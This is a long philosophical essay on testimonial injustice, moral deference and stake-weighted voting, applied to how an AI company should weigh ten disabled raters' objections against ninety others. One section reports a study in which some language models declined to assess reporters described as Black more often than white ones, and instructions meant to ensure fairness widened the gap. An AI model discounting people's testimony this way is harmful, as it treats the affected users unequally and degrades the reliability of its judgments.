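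If the company knew that four in ten were holding back, it could ignore the group's approvals and count each objection as 10/6, or about 1.7. That would recover the missing objections without giving anyone more than one vote's worth of influence. But to learn how many raters were holding back, the company would have to make it safe for them to answer honestly, and it could then use the honest answers.

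### Restoring credibility and exceeding it

Fricker thinks a listener obviously has a duty to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) measures testimonial injustice as the gap between how reliable a speaker is and how much credibility others give her. If a disabled rater judges correctly 70% of the time and a reviewer treats her as right 60% of the time, the deficit is ten percentage points. The reviewer should correct it by treating her as right 70% of the time, but the injustice gives no reason to go up to 80%.

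Whether the rater then ends up with more weight than other people depends on how reliable those people are. If they are also right 70% of the time, she deserves the same weight as they do. If they are right only 60% of the time, she deserves more because she is the better judge, and the argument now relies on the epistemic advantage thesis. Prejudice might explain why the company hadn't noticed that she was better, but it isn't evidence that she is.

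Some increases in a group's weight only cancel a discount. Suppose a faulty filter throws away half of the disabled raters' labels, and the company can't fix it before training begins. Counting each surviving label twice would bring the group back to one vote per person. In the original case every label already counts once, so doubling the weight of the ten would give them more than equal weight, which would need a separate justification.

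Society may owe the ten something for the times people have ignored them, but a history of being disbelieved doesn't make a person's next judgment more likely to be right. The jurors should have believed Tom Robinson because of the evidence, including his injured arm. If they had wrongly disbelieved another defendant in the past, that wouldn't be evidence of his innocence now.

Individual listeners can't easily tell how prejudiced they are. Kay and colleagues describe Fricker's remedy as a habit of noticing one's bias towards a speaker and correcting for it. A listener who does this has to guess how much to correct, and may end up believing the speaker too much. That could still be better than not correcting at all, especially if wrongly dismissing a complaint does more harm than wrongly accepting one. But the listener would then be believing the speaker more out of caution, without evidence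 that the speaker is unusually reliable.

### A test with a known answer

Credibility deficits are hard to measure because people rarely know exactly how much credibility a speaker deserves. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a game that has a correct answer. One urn contains mostly red chips and another contains the same proportion of blue ones. The researchers tell a language model the proportions and the probability that the red urn is in play, show it one chip, and ask it to judge which urn the chip came from. A simulated participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this. It has to estimate the reporter's reliability as a number q between 0 and 1, and then update its belief about the urn.

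Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red. The chance of hearing "red" from each urn is then

P("red" | red urn) = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

P("red" | blue urn) = 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)

If q is 0.8, these are 0.62 and 0.38, so a model that began with even odds should become 62% confident in the red urn. If q is 0.5, both are 0.5 and the report changes nothing. A model that answers 0.5 has in effect ignored the report, which Arnold and colleagues count as declining to assess the reporter. This seems to be a separate decision from mild distrust, because many answers were exactly 0.5 and almost none fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

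The researchers ran 6,600 sessions across ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, where the same model at low and at high reasoning effort counts as two configurations. Only the description of the reporter varied systematically. The 22 descriptions included "another participant", a left-handed participant, a Black male professor and a white schoolgirl. Some of the results for reporters described as Black or white were:

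| Configuration | Declined, Black | Declined, white | Mean q if assessed, Black | Mean q if assessed, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

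Luna at high effort had the widest gap. It threw out nearly half of the reports from Black reporters, yet it trusted those reporters slightly more than white ones whenever it assessed them. Counting each declined report as 0.5, the average credibility was

Black reporters: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69

White reporters: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78

An auditor who looked only at the assessed reports would have concluded that Luna favoured Black reporters a little.

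The gap was far from universal. Opus never declined anyone, and Terra declined white reporters more often than Black ones. A safety layer blocked 66% of Claude Fable 5.1's sessions with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white one before the model could answer. The wording of the description also mattered. Luna often mentioned race when it declined a participant described as "Black", but never when it declined one described as "negro" in the Spanish version of the game.

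Two obvious fixes made Luna decline more reporters at low effort. Adding a warning that the reports were not always accurate raised the share it declined from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white ones, widening the gap from 21 points to 35. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant led it to decline between 63% and 93% of every group, including reporters with no description.

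Keeping score worked better. In a version with twelve rounds, the program scored the model's stated reliability each time as

score = 1 − (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. After each round, the model also saw the reporter's chip. By the last rounds, the gap between Black and white reporters with identical records had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested this way. Scoring alone was not enough. When Luna at low effort got scores but never learned whether a report was true, it stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds.

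Arnold and colleagues attribute the deficit to training that teaches models not to use race or gender in judging people. Some models seem to respond to this training by not judging the person at all. The experiment tested only finished models, so it can't separate the effect of this training from other causes. If Arnold and colleagues are right, Fricker's definition doesn't quite fit, because the deficit comes from an attempt to avoid prejudice, though the reporter's information is still lost.

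In this game every reporter deserved the same credibility, 0.8, and the successful remedy moved the models towards giving everyone that amount. The result therefore supports restoring equal credit, but not a premium. The reports were also factual rather than moral. Arnold and colleagues could show the model the reporter's chip, but a company has nothing similar to reveal after a rater calls a reply demeaning. The company could check some of the facts behind the judgment, such as how often the chatbot praises disabled users for ordinary activities, but those facts wouldn't settle whether such praise is wrong.

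### Whether losing a vote is a credibility deficit

Luna discarded reports before they could affect its answer, whereas in the hundred-rater case the company counts all ten objectors' answers, and the other ninety people outvote them. A committee member who loses a vote nine to one can't conclude from the vote alone that the others thought her unreliable, because they may have respected her judgment and still disagreed with it.

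Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, describes a subtler possibility. Male scientists give their female colleagues the high credibility that the evidence supports. But each man, without any evidence, considers himself more reliable still, so he never accepts what the women tell him. Lackey calls this hearer-excess testimonial injustice, because the listeners give themselves too much credit. The ninety could be guilty of it if each of them agreed that disabled people are good judges of pity but felt sure of his own ability to recognize kindness.

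In the case as described, however, the raters work separately and never learn what the ten think, so they can hardly have refused to believe the ten's testimony. The accusation would be much stronger if the company showed the raters the ten's reasons and the raters dismissed them.

The company is in a different position, because it receives all hundred labels. Lackey argues that some of the worst testimonial injustice may occur when a listener never considers whether a speaker is credible, as when male scientists form no opinion of their female colleagues' reliability because they don't intend to rely on them. She doesn't think people must assess everyone they hear. A surgeon can ignore the nurses' remarks about the weather during an operation. But the company asked for these judgments, and if all ninety non-disabled raters say no, the pattern is striking. If the ten objections were distributed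 among the hundred raters at random, the chance that they would come from exactly the ten disabled raters would be about one in 17 trillion.

This shows that disability has something to do with the disagreement, but not that the ten are right. A company that took the majority label without looking into the disagreement would be ignoring evidence about its own question, even though it had counted every vote. It would owe the ten an investigation, after which it might keep the majority's label, adopt the minority's, or ask a better question. A rater who objected alone because she had misread the instructions would deserve the same attention, but the company would soon find that her objection had no bearing on the reply.

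### Institutions as listeners

A company can also lose marginalized people's testimony even if no one there is prejudiced. If its software drops raters who often disagree with the majority, it will drop disabled raters more often on questions about pity. Telling staff to listen better would not fix this.

Elizabeth Anderson made a similar point against Fricker in 2012. She argued that individual virtue is a weak remedy for testimonial injustice, partly because people have trouble noticing and controlling their biases. Speakers can also receive too little credibility without any prejudice in the listener. If a society gives one group worse schools, members of that group will have fewer of the signs people use to judge credibility, such as standard grammar or a degree. A listener who relies on those signs in good faith will pass the injustice on. Anderson wanted to change institutions, above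 all by integrating groups so that their members would inquire together as equals.

Fricker's *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* extends her account to institutions. It argues that police forces, juries and complaints panels also need the virtue of testimonial justice, because people who can't get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment are not politically free.

The natural reforms for the company would change what happens before the count. It could compare how often its filters remove disabled and non-disabled raters, let raters appeal their removal, and have disabled staff help write the rules. If the filters had been discarding good labels, these changes would give the ten more influence than before, though no rater would have more than one vote.

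### The dispute over too much credibility

Giving marginalized people more credibility than they deserve may seem harmless. Fricker held that excess credibility usually benefits a speaker and isn't in itself a testimonial injustice. She allowed an exception for a man whom others flatter all his life until he becomes too arrogant to learn. She also thought that credibility, unlike money, doesn't generally run short, so trusting one person more needn't mean trusting another less.

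José Medina challenged this in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (2011), arguing that people judge credibility by comparison, so an excess for some goes together with a deficit for others. Tom Robinson's trial seems to fit, since the jury weighed his word against that of his white accusers, overrating theirs and underrating his.

In a weighted vote, influence is limited. If the company triples the weight of the ten, they hold 30 of 120 votes, so their share rises from 10% to 25% and everyone else's falls from 90% to 75%. The ninety may include people from other marginalized groups, who would also lose influence. Quaresmini and colleagues similarly observe that attention is scarce in ranking and recommendation systems, so unearned credibility for dominant users can directly create a deficit for marginalized ones.

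Giving someone too much credibility can also harm her. Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, imagines a shopper who asks a stranger where to find dryer sheets and, when the stranger says she doesn't work there, protests that the stranger is a woman. In another example, a seminar is discussing an article about Black men. When the conversation flags, the professor turns to the only student of colour, a Black woman, and asks about her experience. She may know little about the subject, but the others expect her to speak for a whole group. Davis thinks this treats people as interchangeable with everyone who shares their identity, and welcomes them only as long as they supply the group's point of view. The pressure can also make someone too anxious or angry to pass on what she does know.

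Lackey adds that giving someone too much credibility can itself be insulting. A person who assumes that a Black man must be an expert on drugs overrates his knowledge and wrongs him by doing so.

These objections apply to credibility based on stereotypes. Davis accepts that many marginalized people do experience the world differently and know things because of it, so giving weight to someone's demonstrated knowledge isn't the wrong she describes. A company that triples the weight of everyone who ticks "disabled" is acting more like the professor in the seminar. A deaf rater may know little about how strangers treat wheelchair users, and disabled raters often disagree about ableism even when they share a type of disability. The company could ask each rater what she has experience with and let her skip the rest. That would give it a better basis for deciding whose judgment to consult, and the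 deaf rater wouldn't have to speak for people whose lives she doesn't know.

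## Whether outsiders should defer or only listen and inquire

Philosophers who agree that marginalized people often know more about their own oppression still disagree about whether others should defer to them. To defer is to adopt another person's judgment as one's own because that person is better placed to judge. Suppose the company asks raters about their experience, and a wheelchair user who hears remarks like the chatbot's every week says the reply is demeaning. The company would be deferring to her if it took her word for it and recorded the reply as wrong. It could instead treat her answer as a reason to look into the matter and then make up its own mind.

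### Taking someone's word about a wrong

In 1992 the American philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that people owe "moral deference" to members of what he called diminished social categories, groups that a society unjustly undervalues. He meant a presumption in favour of a person's account of her own experiences. If a Black woman in a white society says that she has experienced racism, her listeners should take the charge especially seriously, though contrary evidence can override the presumption.

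The philosopher Karen Jones (1999) bases an argument on the case of a man named Peter. According to Wiland's (1999) review, Peter had lived for two years in a cooperative house where newcomers needed everyone's consent. Several times, women in the house vetoed male applicants who seemed sexist to them. Peter opposed sexism but was bad at spotting it, and he thought it irresponsible simply to trust the women's judgment. He came to see the vetoes as unjust and moved out. Jones thinks he should have believed the women.

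Wiland doubted that Peter would have had to borrow a moral judgment. The women could have told him that an applicant treated men and women differently, and his own principles would have condemned that. Jones replied that almost all social norms treat men and women differently, so learning this wouldn't have told Peter much. He needed to hear that the treatment was sexist, which is a moral judgment. Calling something demeaning is also a moral judgment. The company can believe what the ten say about how often disabled people hear such praise and how it makes them feel without deferring to them morally. It defers only when it also takes their word that the reply is demeaning.

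Wiland also suggested that moral trust is mostly about advice, meaning someone's judgment of what to do. Jones answered that an adviser usually has to know a great deal about the person who will act, whereas strangers can give one another testimony. The raters are strangers to the company, and few of them could advise it on how the chatbot should talk to everyone. Yet training turns a rater's testimony that the reply is demeaning directly into a change in the chatbot's behaviour, as if it were advice.

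### Pure and impure deference

Doubts about moral deference are strongest when it is pure. The philosopher Sarah McGrath calls deference pure when the listener takes the speaker's word on a moral question even though both have the same non-moral information. It is impure when the speaker knows relevant non-moral facts that the listener doesn't. Suppose two people have read the same chatbot exchanges and the same research on disability, and one of them calls the chatbot's reply wrong. The other defers purely by accepting that verdict without seeing why it is right. Deference is impure when someone who has never received such a remark takes the word of a wheelchair user who has received hundreds.

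The philosopher Alison Hills calls moral testimony "pure" when it comes without reasons. The ten labels are pure in this sense, since each is only a tick in a box. But believing them would be impure deference in McGrath's sense, because the ten know things that the company doesn't. The company could get testimony that isn't pure in Hills's sense by asking the ten for their reasons.

### A duty to believe and a duty to act

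In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams defend a duty of impure deference. They imagine a restaurant that marks its all-gender bathroom with a mermaid or an alien. A non-binary customer tells the owner, who is not non-binary, that the sign is harmful, but doesn't explain why. Pearlman and Williams think the owner ought to believe the customer and take the sign down.

According to Pearlman and Williams, a listener has good reason to believe a speaker when the listener justifiably thinks the speaker knows more about the matter, has no good overriding reason against the claim, and should trust the speaker's assurance that it is true. They also consider it disrespectful to refuse to believe members of a marginalized group about that group's experience, because doing so either ignores their expertise or treats them as people who can't make moral claims on others. They think these moral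 reasons make believing the speaker a duty rather than just permissible, though other considerations can override that duty.

To argue against the claim, the ninety would need better evidence than the kindness of the chatbot's reply, such as evidence that many wheelchair users welcome this kind of reply. The restaurant's sign was well meant too, and Pearlman and Williams don't count good intentions as evidence that it was harmless.

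The duty also covers acting on testimony that the listener does not believe. Pearlman and Williams give the example of a friend who says that a teacher molested her at school, but who has lied once before about a related matter. The listener may be unable to believe her, but it would still be right to comfort her and to warn her before she watches a film with sexual violence. On their account, belief is all or nothing, but people can act on testimony to a greater or lesser degree.

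A company can use this idea when it isn't sure who is right. It could stop the chatbot from sending pitying replies without concluding that the ten have judged correctly, just as the owner could take down the sign while still puzzled by the complaint. Caution has a greater downside for the company, though, because it may take away something that other users value, such as the comfort that a man who has just lost a leg was hoping for, whereas the owner loses only a joke.

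Pearlman and Williams also hold that if one person's testimony conflicts with a consensus in the group, the listener should at least suspend belief. If there is no consensus and no reason to trust one speaker more than another, the listener no longer has a duty to defer to any of them and has to investigate or use her own judgment. In the hundred-rater case, the ten unanimous raters look like a consensus, although ten people can't establish what disabled people in general think. Smith and colleagues found that real disabled raters agree much less, so the company would often have to investigate further.

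### Boiled eggs and the philosopher

In 2022 Chamberlain was teaching philosophy in an English prison when a man he calls Nick remarked that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years. Nick thought this was a real injustice, and Chamberlain believed him. Chamberlain still can't fully explain what made it unjust, and the kitchen may have had sensible reasons, such as the difficulty of boiling eggs safely for so many people. But he had never gone years without a cheap, ordinary food on top of the other humiliations of a long sentence, and he doubts he would have recognized the injustice by himself.

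He argues more broadly that an act can seem trivial to outsiders because they see it in isolation, whereas marginalized people experience it alongside many related wrongs. One pitying reply from a chatbot might seem trivial to outsiders in the same way that one missing egg does.

Chamberlain argues that philosophers should begin by trusting the moral testimony of marginalized groups, though they may feel that their job is to take nothing on trust. He thinks they should then examine it together with the people who gave it, in long-term discussions that benefit both sides, and they may find that their trust was misplaced. He thinks the historical record favours starting with trust because disabled people, not philosophers, recognized the wrongs of institutional care and developed inclusive language about disability.

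The philosopher David Borman holds the rival view that everyone is the best judge of their own interests, so people should defer to anyone whose experience differs from theirs. On Borman's view, the man who has lost his leg would have as much authority about comfort as the ten have about pity. Chamberlain objects with a case in which men complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs, and the women disagree. The men know what it is like to lose out, and the women know what it is like to get jobs that women before them were unjustly refused. Chamberlain would trust the women, because they are better placed to see how the change fits into a wider pattern of injustice.

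That seems right, but he also relies on the history of employment, which anyone can learn. Someone who knew this history could side with the women without deferring to them. In the prison, he had little besides Nick's word. Deference matters most when outsiders have the least independent evidence, but that is also when it is hardest for them to tell whether they have deferred to the right person. By Pearlman and Williams's standards, Chamberlain should at least find out whether other prisoners feel the same way about eggs.

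### Borrowed verdicts and understanding

A person who borrows a moral belief may not understand it. Chamberlain uses Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain this in her own words;
3. conclude that it is wrong when given the reason;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason;
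5. give the right reason when told that the act is wrong;
6. give the right reason in a similar case.

The restaurant owner who takes down the mermaid because a customer said so may be unable to do most of this. Hills thinks this inability matters because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the right reasons, which requires understanding. McGrath argues similarly and adds that someone who lacks moral knowledge will have trouble identifying moral experts. Chamberlain answers that anyone who can identify marginalized people can identify people with the relevant expertise. But if people have to earn a standpoint, some marginalized people may lack that expertise.

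Hills allows that having knowledge without understanding is better than having neither. Pearlman and Williams add that outsiders can't fully understand the reasons anyway, because they haven't had the experience. But outsiders still learn something, they argue, when they hear that an act is wrong because it is racist. Boey (2020), in *Moral Expertise, Marginalisation, & Deference*, disputes the claim about moral worth. Boey argues that in some situations people ought to be moved by a concern for doing the right thing in itself, and that someone who defers out of that concern can deserve credit for it.

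The obvious remedy is to ask for reasons. Pearlman and Williams think that marginalized people can usually give them, but that listeners should be prepared for them to decline, since explaining their oppression to strangers is tiring and often unpaid work. Chamberlain doubts that people can usually give reasons. He cites studies by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which most participants immediately condemned offensive but harmless acts, couldn't say why, and stuck to their verdict. Chamberlain points out that people may have good reasons they can't put into words.

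The ten may also have no good reasons, and an outsider can't tell this apart from having good reasons they can't explain. Many of the ninety might be just as unable to explain why the chatbot's reply is kind. A missing explanation is therefore only weak evidence against the ten, but it doesn't count in their favour either.

The philosopher Katharina Sodoma proposes a middle course between deferring and waiting to understand. In one example, a stranger in a bar looks a woman named Alice up and down and says "Nice dress". Her friend Ben imagines the scene from her side, feels some of her anger, and comes to see why the remark was sexist. Another friend, Carl, also tries to imagine it from her side, but he pictures a compliment and feels pleased, which leaves him less likely to believe Alice than before he tried. Sodoma concludes that listeners should try to empathize, but shouldn't make their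 own understanding a condition of accepting what the speaker says. If they can't believe it, they can adopt it as a working premise and keep trying to empathize. One of the ninety could easily repeat Carl's mistake by imagining hearing the chatbot's praise only once.

Dular (2017), in *Moral Testimony under Oppression*, argues that people have a moral duty not to defer when they are uncertain and believe that someone else is more reliable, because oppressive hierarchies help to produce both the uncertainty and the belief. For example, a disabled rater who has heard all her life that she is oversensitive may doubt her own reaction to a reply and trust a confident colleague who finds the reply charming. If she adopts his view, her label results from the same hierarchy that made her doubt herself.

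This is a good reason for the company to collect labels separately and not to weight them by how sure each rater sounds. It is less clearly a reason for a non-disabled manager not to defer to a disabled rater, since that deference goes against the usual hierarchy. But the problem could recur if the manager believed only the most educated or articulate of the ten.

### Companies and models that borrow judgments

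The worry about understanding applies differently when a chatbot relies on other people's moral judgments. Moral worth hardly matters, since the woman with the new job wants a reply that doesn't demean her and doesn't care whether the chatbot deserves credit for it. But Hills's list also includes the ability to handle similar cases, and a chatbot needs that ability more than any restaurant owner does, because nearly every conversation it has is new.

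A single label is a poor guide to new cases. A reward model trained on the verdict that the pitying reply is wrong could learn a rule against expressing sympathy, against mentioning a user's disability, against praising disabled people, or against treating ordinary activities as feats. The original reply breaks all four rules. But the first rule would stop the chatbot from comforting the man who has just lost his leg, the second from giving a wheelchair user directions to a step-free entrance, and the third from congratulating a wheelchair racer on a medal.

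If the ten said they object to praise for merely leaving the house, the company would know which rule they meant. More labels could also partly replace reasons. If the ten also judged the directions, the medal and a few hundred other replies, the first three rules would no longer fit the data. Giving more labels would suit people who, like Nick, recognize a wrong more easily than they can explain it.

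The people at the company need reasons for other purposes, since they may have to write a principle for the chatbot's constitution and defend it. Pearlman and Williams imagine an employee who asks the owner why the mermaid sign is coming down. The owner can say only that a customer called it offensive and had no time to explain, which may not convince the employee. The company would be in the same position if it could cite only ten ticks in a spreadsheet to a user who complained that the chatbot had become cold.

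This doesn't mean that everyone involved has to work out the reasons alone. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that people can take moral reasons, as well as verdicts, from others, and they criticize other philosophers for overlooking the importance of deliberating and deciding together. An employee who had talked to the ten could pass their reasons on to the people who write the constitution, even if neither the employee nor the writers had received the pity themselves.

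Part of the case for deference doesn't apply to models. Pearlman and Williams hold that a speaker who gives her assurance takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, much as someone making a promise does, and that the listener can feel betrayed if it turns out to be false. A reward model has no such relationship with the raters, because it only fits scores to their comparisons. The company, however, asked the raters a question, so it can disrespect them by ignoring the answer.

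### Who is in the room, and what deference costs

A freelance journalist named Helen offered the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò a story she had been planning, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò explains in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* why the offer troubled him. Helen was picturing someone from a poor, segregated neighbourhood, but he was a professor whose Nigerian parents had entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers. The advantages that set him apart from the people she pictured were also the reason she was talking to him.

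Táíwò thinks this happens generally. People pass through a long series of filters to get into influential rooms, such as newsrooms and seminar rooms, so the members of a marginalized group who get in tend to differ from those who don't. Deferring to them can give the group's most advantaged members control over its agenda, which he calls elite capture. The company's panel has filters too. Someone who does rating work needs an internet connection, software she can operate, and enough time and energy, so a disabled person who lives in an institution without a computer won't be one of the ten.

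Táíwò grants that the person in the room may well know more than the others there, and that deferring to her is often better than what people did before. He objects that deference takes for granted who is in the room. In the hundred-rater case, this objection gives the company a reason to look beyond its panel before deciding what disabled people think. It doesn't support the ninety, because they came through similar filters and lack the ten's experience.

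Táíwò argues that deference also harms both parties. It gives those who defer cover for moral cowardice, since they can leave to others a responsibility that everyone shares. People who have suffered are then expected to carry that burden alone and to treat their suffering as a qualification. He doubts that suffering usually teaches much, and writes that "oppression is not a prep school". Pearlman and Williams reply that trauma can distort a person's judgment but doesn't generally cancel the duty to defer. If it did, people would also have to discount what refugees say about war. They add that privilege distorts judgment too.

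Táíwò prefers what the residents of Flint did when officials dismissed their complaints about the water. They worked with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sampling kits to neighbours, and helped expose a state report that had left out two contaminated samples. They needed the lead removed, and that didn't require anyone to understand how it felt to drink poisoned water. The company, by contrast, has to find out how it feels to receive a demeaning reply, among other things. Disabled people and the company's researchers could still design a study together. Táíwò answered Helen by suggesting that they write something together.

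### Whether outsiders have an excuse

Some people defer because they think outsiders can't understand. Tilton calls this the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. It holds that socially dominant people face inescapable limits on what they can know about oppression they don't experience, and that these limits affect important matters. Tilton thinks the thesis is false, and harmful because it lets people avoid blame for their ignorance by treating it as something they can't help.

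Tilton's counterexample is a pair of white feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published an influential book that analysed rape as a means of social control. Angela Davis pointed out that the book also drew on the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Gerda Lerner had criticized this myth in 1972 and explained how it also served to degrade Black women. Brownmiller's race helps to explain her error, but Lerner avoided it although she was also white. Lerner also wrote that Black women had seen the connection between the myth and their own degradation very clearly and had been early in the fight against lynching, which suggests that outsiders might learn about it from them.

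But few of the ninety will have read what Lerner had, so the company may have reason to defer even if Tilton is right.

In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole accept deference of this kind in other fields. Most people believe climate scientists because they lack the time to do the research themselves, though in principle they could. Tilton and Toole call this practical deference. They call deference "pure" when the truth is out of the listener's reach, and they read Pearlman and Williams as calling for it. Pearlman and Williams's text only partly supports this reading. They say that outsiders can't have certain experiences and so can't fully understand the reasons, but they also say that the duty they propose concerns speakers who have more non-moral information, and much of that information is available to anyone who looks for it.

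If the company defers only because it is short of time, the remaining objection is to making a habit of it. Pearlman and Williams themselves say that people who defer consider the matter settled and stop checking whether the claim is true. Tilton and Toole call this epistemic laziness. The owner who takes down the mermaid without knowing why it was harmful won't recognize the next harmful sign, can't persuade other owners, and will have to ask the same overworked people every time.

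Pearlman and Williams answer that deference can be the start of learning. The owner may read what other non-binary people have written about such signs, as long as she believes the customer and isn't looking for ways to undermine the testimony. That condition is reasonable between two people in a restaurant but hard for a company to accept, because testing a label means looking for signs that it is wrong. A company that exempted some labels from testing would not notice when a rater had misread the question.

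Tilton and Toole conclude that standpoint theory calls for inclusion, not deference. They still want socially dominant people to give "special weight" to marginalized people's testimony on topics where marginalization is relevant, and to keep inquiring. Any surprising claim should make the listener ask why the speaker believes it, so a disabled rater who liked the chatbot's reply would deserve the same curiosity as one who hated it.

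### What the company would do with the ten labels

On Pearlman and Williams's view, the company should adopt the ten's verdict because the ten know more about such remarks, they agree with one another, and the ninety have offered nothing against them except that the reply was well meant. The company would record the reply as wrong and stop the chatbot from sending others like it, unless it learned that disabled people outside the panel disagreed. Chamberlain would also start by believing the ten, but he would want the company to talk with them afterwards.

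Tilton and Toole's special weight is harder to apply to a tick in a box. They have in mind a person who thinks harder about a claim because of who made it, and counting a tick several times doesn't make anyone think harder. In a majority vote, the ten would change the label only if each had more than nine votes, and the result would then be the same as deference. Reward training is more gradual, but weight alone may still achieve little. If the company counts each of the ten three times, the split between the pitying reply and the plain one falls from nine to one to three to one. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from the earlier calculation, the plain reply would then appear about once in 59,000 conversations instead of less than once in three billion.

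Their view therefore fits better with reopening the question. Tuckwell and Yeo, writing for Cardiff University, suggest that if the company knows only which raters are disabled, it should first seek evidence from them, because they are more likely to have relevant experience. Once it knows who has had that experience, who has a reason to understand it, and who is in touch with others like them, it should largely rely on this information instead of disability status. They say that this strategy doesn't justify complete deference, but leave open that moral reasons might justify something closer to it.

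In a reply to a reader, one of them adds that some wrongs are comparative, as when people treat one group as inferior to another, and that a single person's experience may not reveal them. The company could test for this by sending the chatbot the same message about a new job without mentioning the wheelchair. If the chatbot congratulated that user and offered her advice, but told the wheelchair user that she was an inspiration for leaving the house, all hundred raters would have new evidence to consider.

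Reopening the question takes time, and the chatbot keeps talking to people in the meantime. While it investigates, the company could apply Pearlman and Williams's idea of acting without believing. It could keep the chatbot from praising users for ordinary activities and leave its sympathy for recent losses unchanged. Most users would lose very little.

The raters might also still disagree after the investigation. The ninety could listen carefully to the ten's reasons, look at the comparison, and still think the reply is kind. Under deference, the company would at least know whose verdict to adopt. Inclusion is a way of conducting an inquiry, and it has no rule for settling one that leaves people divided.

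## The argument for more weight because more is at stake

If the hundred raters still disagree after hearing one another's reasons, the company could give a larger say to the people the decision affects most. It would not have to show that they are better judges of pity. A tenant should have a say in whether her landlord demolishes her building, even if she knows nothing about architecture. On this view, disabled people have the same sort of claim because the decision affects them.

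### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects her interests, which include whatever helps her life flourish. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are in a national election. Someone with no stake should have no vote, which is why people in one town don't elect the council of another. When only one person has a stake in a decision, such as what to believe, she should have all the power over it, so some individual rights follow from the same principle.

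Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, describes three friends who vote on whether to eat out. Abby and Beth would slightly prefer a restaurant. Charlie is nearly broke and couldn't afford enough to eat there, so she has three times as much at stake. They go out by two votes to one if everyone has one vote, but stay in by three to two if Charlie has three.

The same method can reverse the result among the hundred raters. If the pitying reply again gives 1 unit of satisfaction to each of the ninety and takes 20 from each of the ten, the ten cast 200 votes against it and the ninety cast 90 for it. The ten would win whenever each of them had more than nine times as much at stake as each of the others.

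Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved a general version of this result. If I(x) measures how well a person's interests fare under option x, her weight in a vote between x and y is

weight = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

Each person votes for the option that is better for her, so the votes for an option add up to what its supporters would gain from it. The option with more votes therefore has the higher total of f(I). If f leaves the numbers unchanged, that option has the most well-being overall. If f rises more slowly as people become better off, gains to the badly off count for more. With a square root, for example, raising someone from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone else from 100 to 121.

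Even a company that can measure stakes this well needs a vote, because weights reflect how much a decision matters to someone and leave open which option she would choose. The company may be confident that remarks about disability matter more to disabled users, but it still has to ask them which remarks they want. Its estimates also don't have to be exact. In the example, any estimate above nine gives the same result as the true figure of 20. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) proves more generally that errors in the weights worsen the guarantee on lost welfare only in proportion to their size.

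People who don't care about maximizing welfare can support weighting votes by stakes because they value autonomy. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three voters and three decisions, each of which matters enormously to a different voter and very little to the other two. With equal votes, each voter could lose the decision that matters most to her and win the two she hardly cares about. An AI company could produce this pattern by polling everyone separately about pity towards disabled people, jokes about Islam, and a slur for Roma people. Weighting by stakes would give each group more control over the question that affects it most.

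### Interests and convictions

Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, a stake is an effect on someone's interests, so caring intensely about a question isn't enough to earn extra power. In *For a fair compromise, don't negotiate, deliberate!*, the philosopher Friderike Spang also argues that whoever has more at stake in a disagreement should concede less, but she counts people's stakes as high when their reasons relate to their identity, their idea of justice or other important values.

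The two measures can differ for the same rater. Suppose one of the ninety belongs to a religious order devoted to comforting the sick, and sees the attack on pity as an attack on everything she lives by. Her stake is large by Spang's measure but small by the other, since the chatbot will never address the reply to her. A company that used Spang's measure would have to give extra weight to strong convictions on any side, and the ten would lose much of their advantage over the most committed of the ninety.

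Spang thinks that people can assess one another's stakes only by explaining their reasons, which the raters' form has no space for. She and Mark Coeckelbergh also wrote a letter responding to a report in *Science* on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that helps divided groups find common ground. Spang's view of compromise implies that any such mediator should be tested for whether its statements require the largest concession from the people with the most to lose. A count of endorsements wouldn't reveal this, because those people may be few and most participants may still endorse the statement.

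### An ally with little to lose

The non-disabled woman who has spent years in the disability rights movement may understand pity better than some of the ten disabled raters do. But she has less at stake than they do, because no chatbot will tell her that she is an inspiration for leaving the house. Her judgment should count for more than most raters' if weight depends on reliability, but only about as much as the other non-disabled raters' if it depends on stakes.

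Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give her extra votes. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes each, arguing that knowing more doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. She could still have great influence by persuading other raters, who would then vote on reasons they had accepted for themselves.

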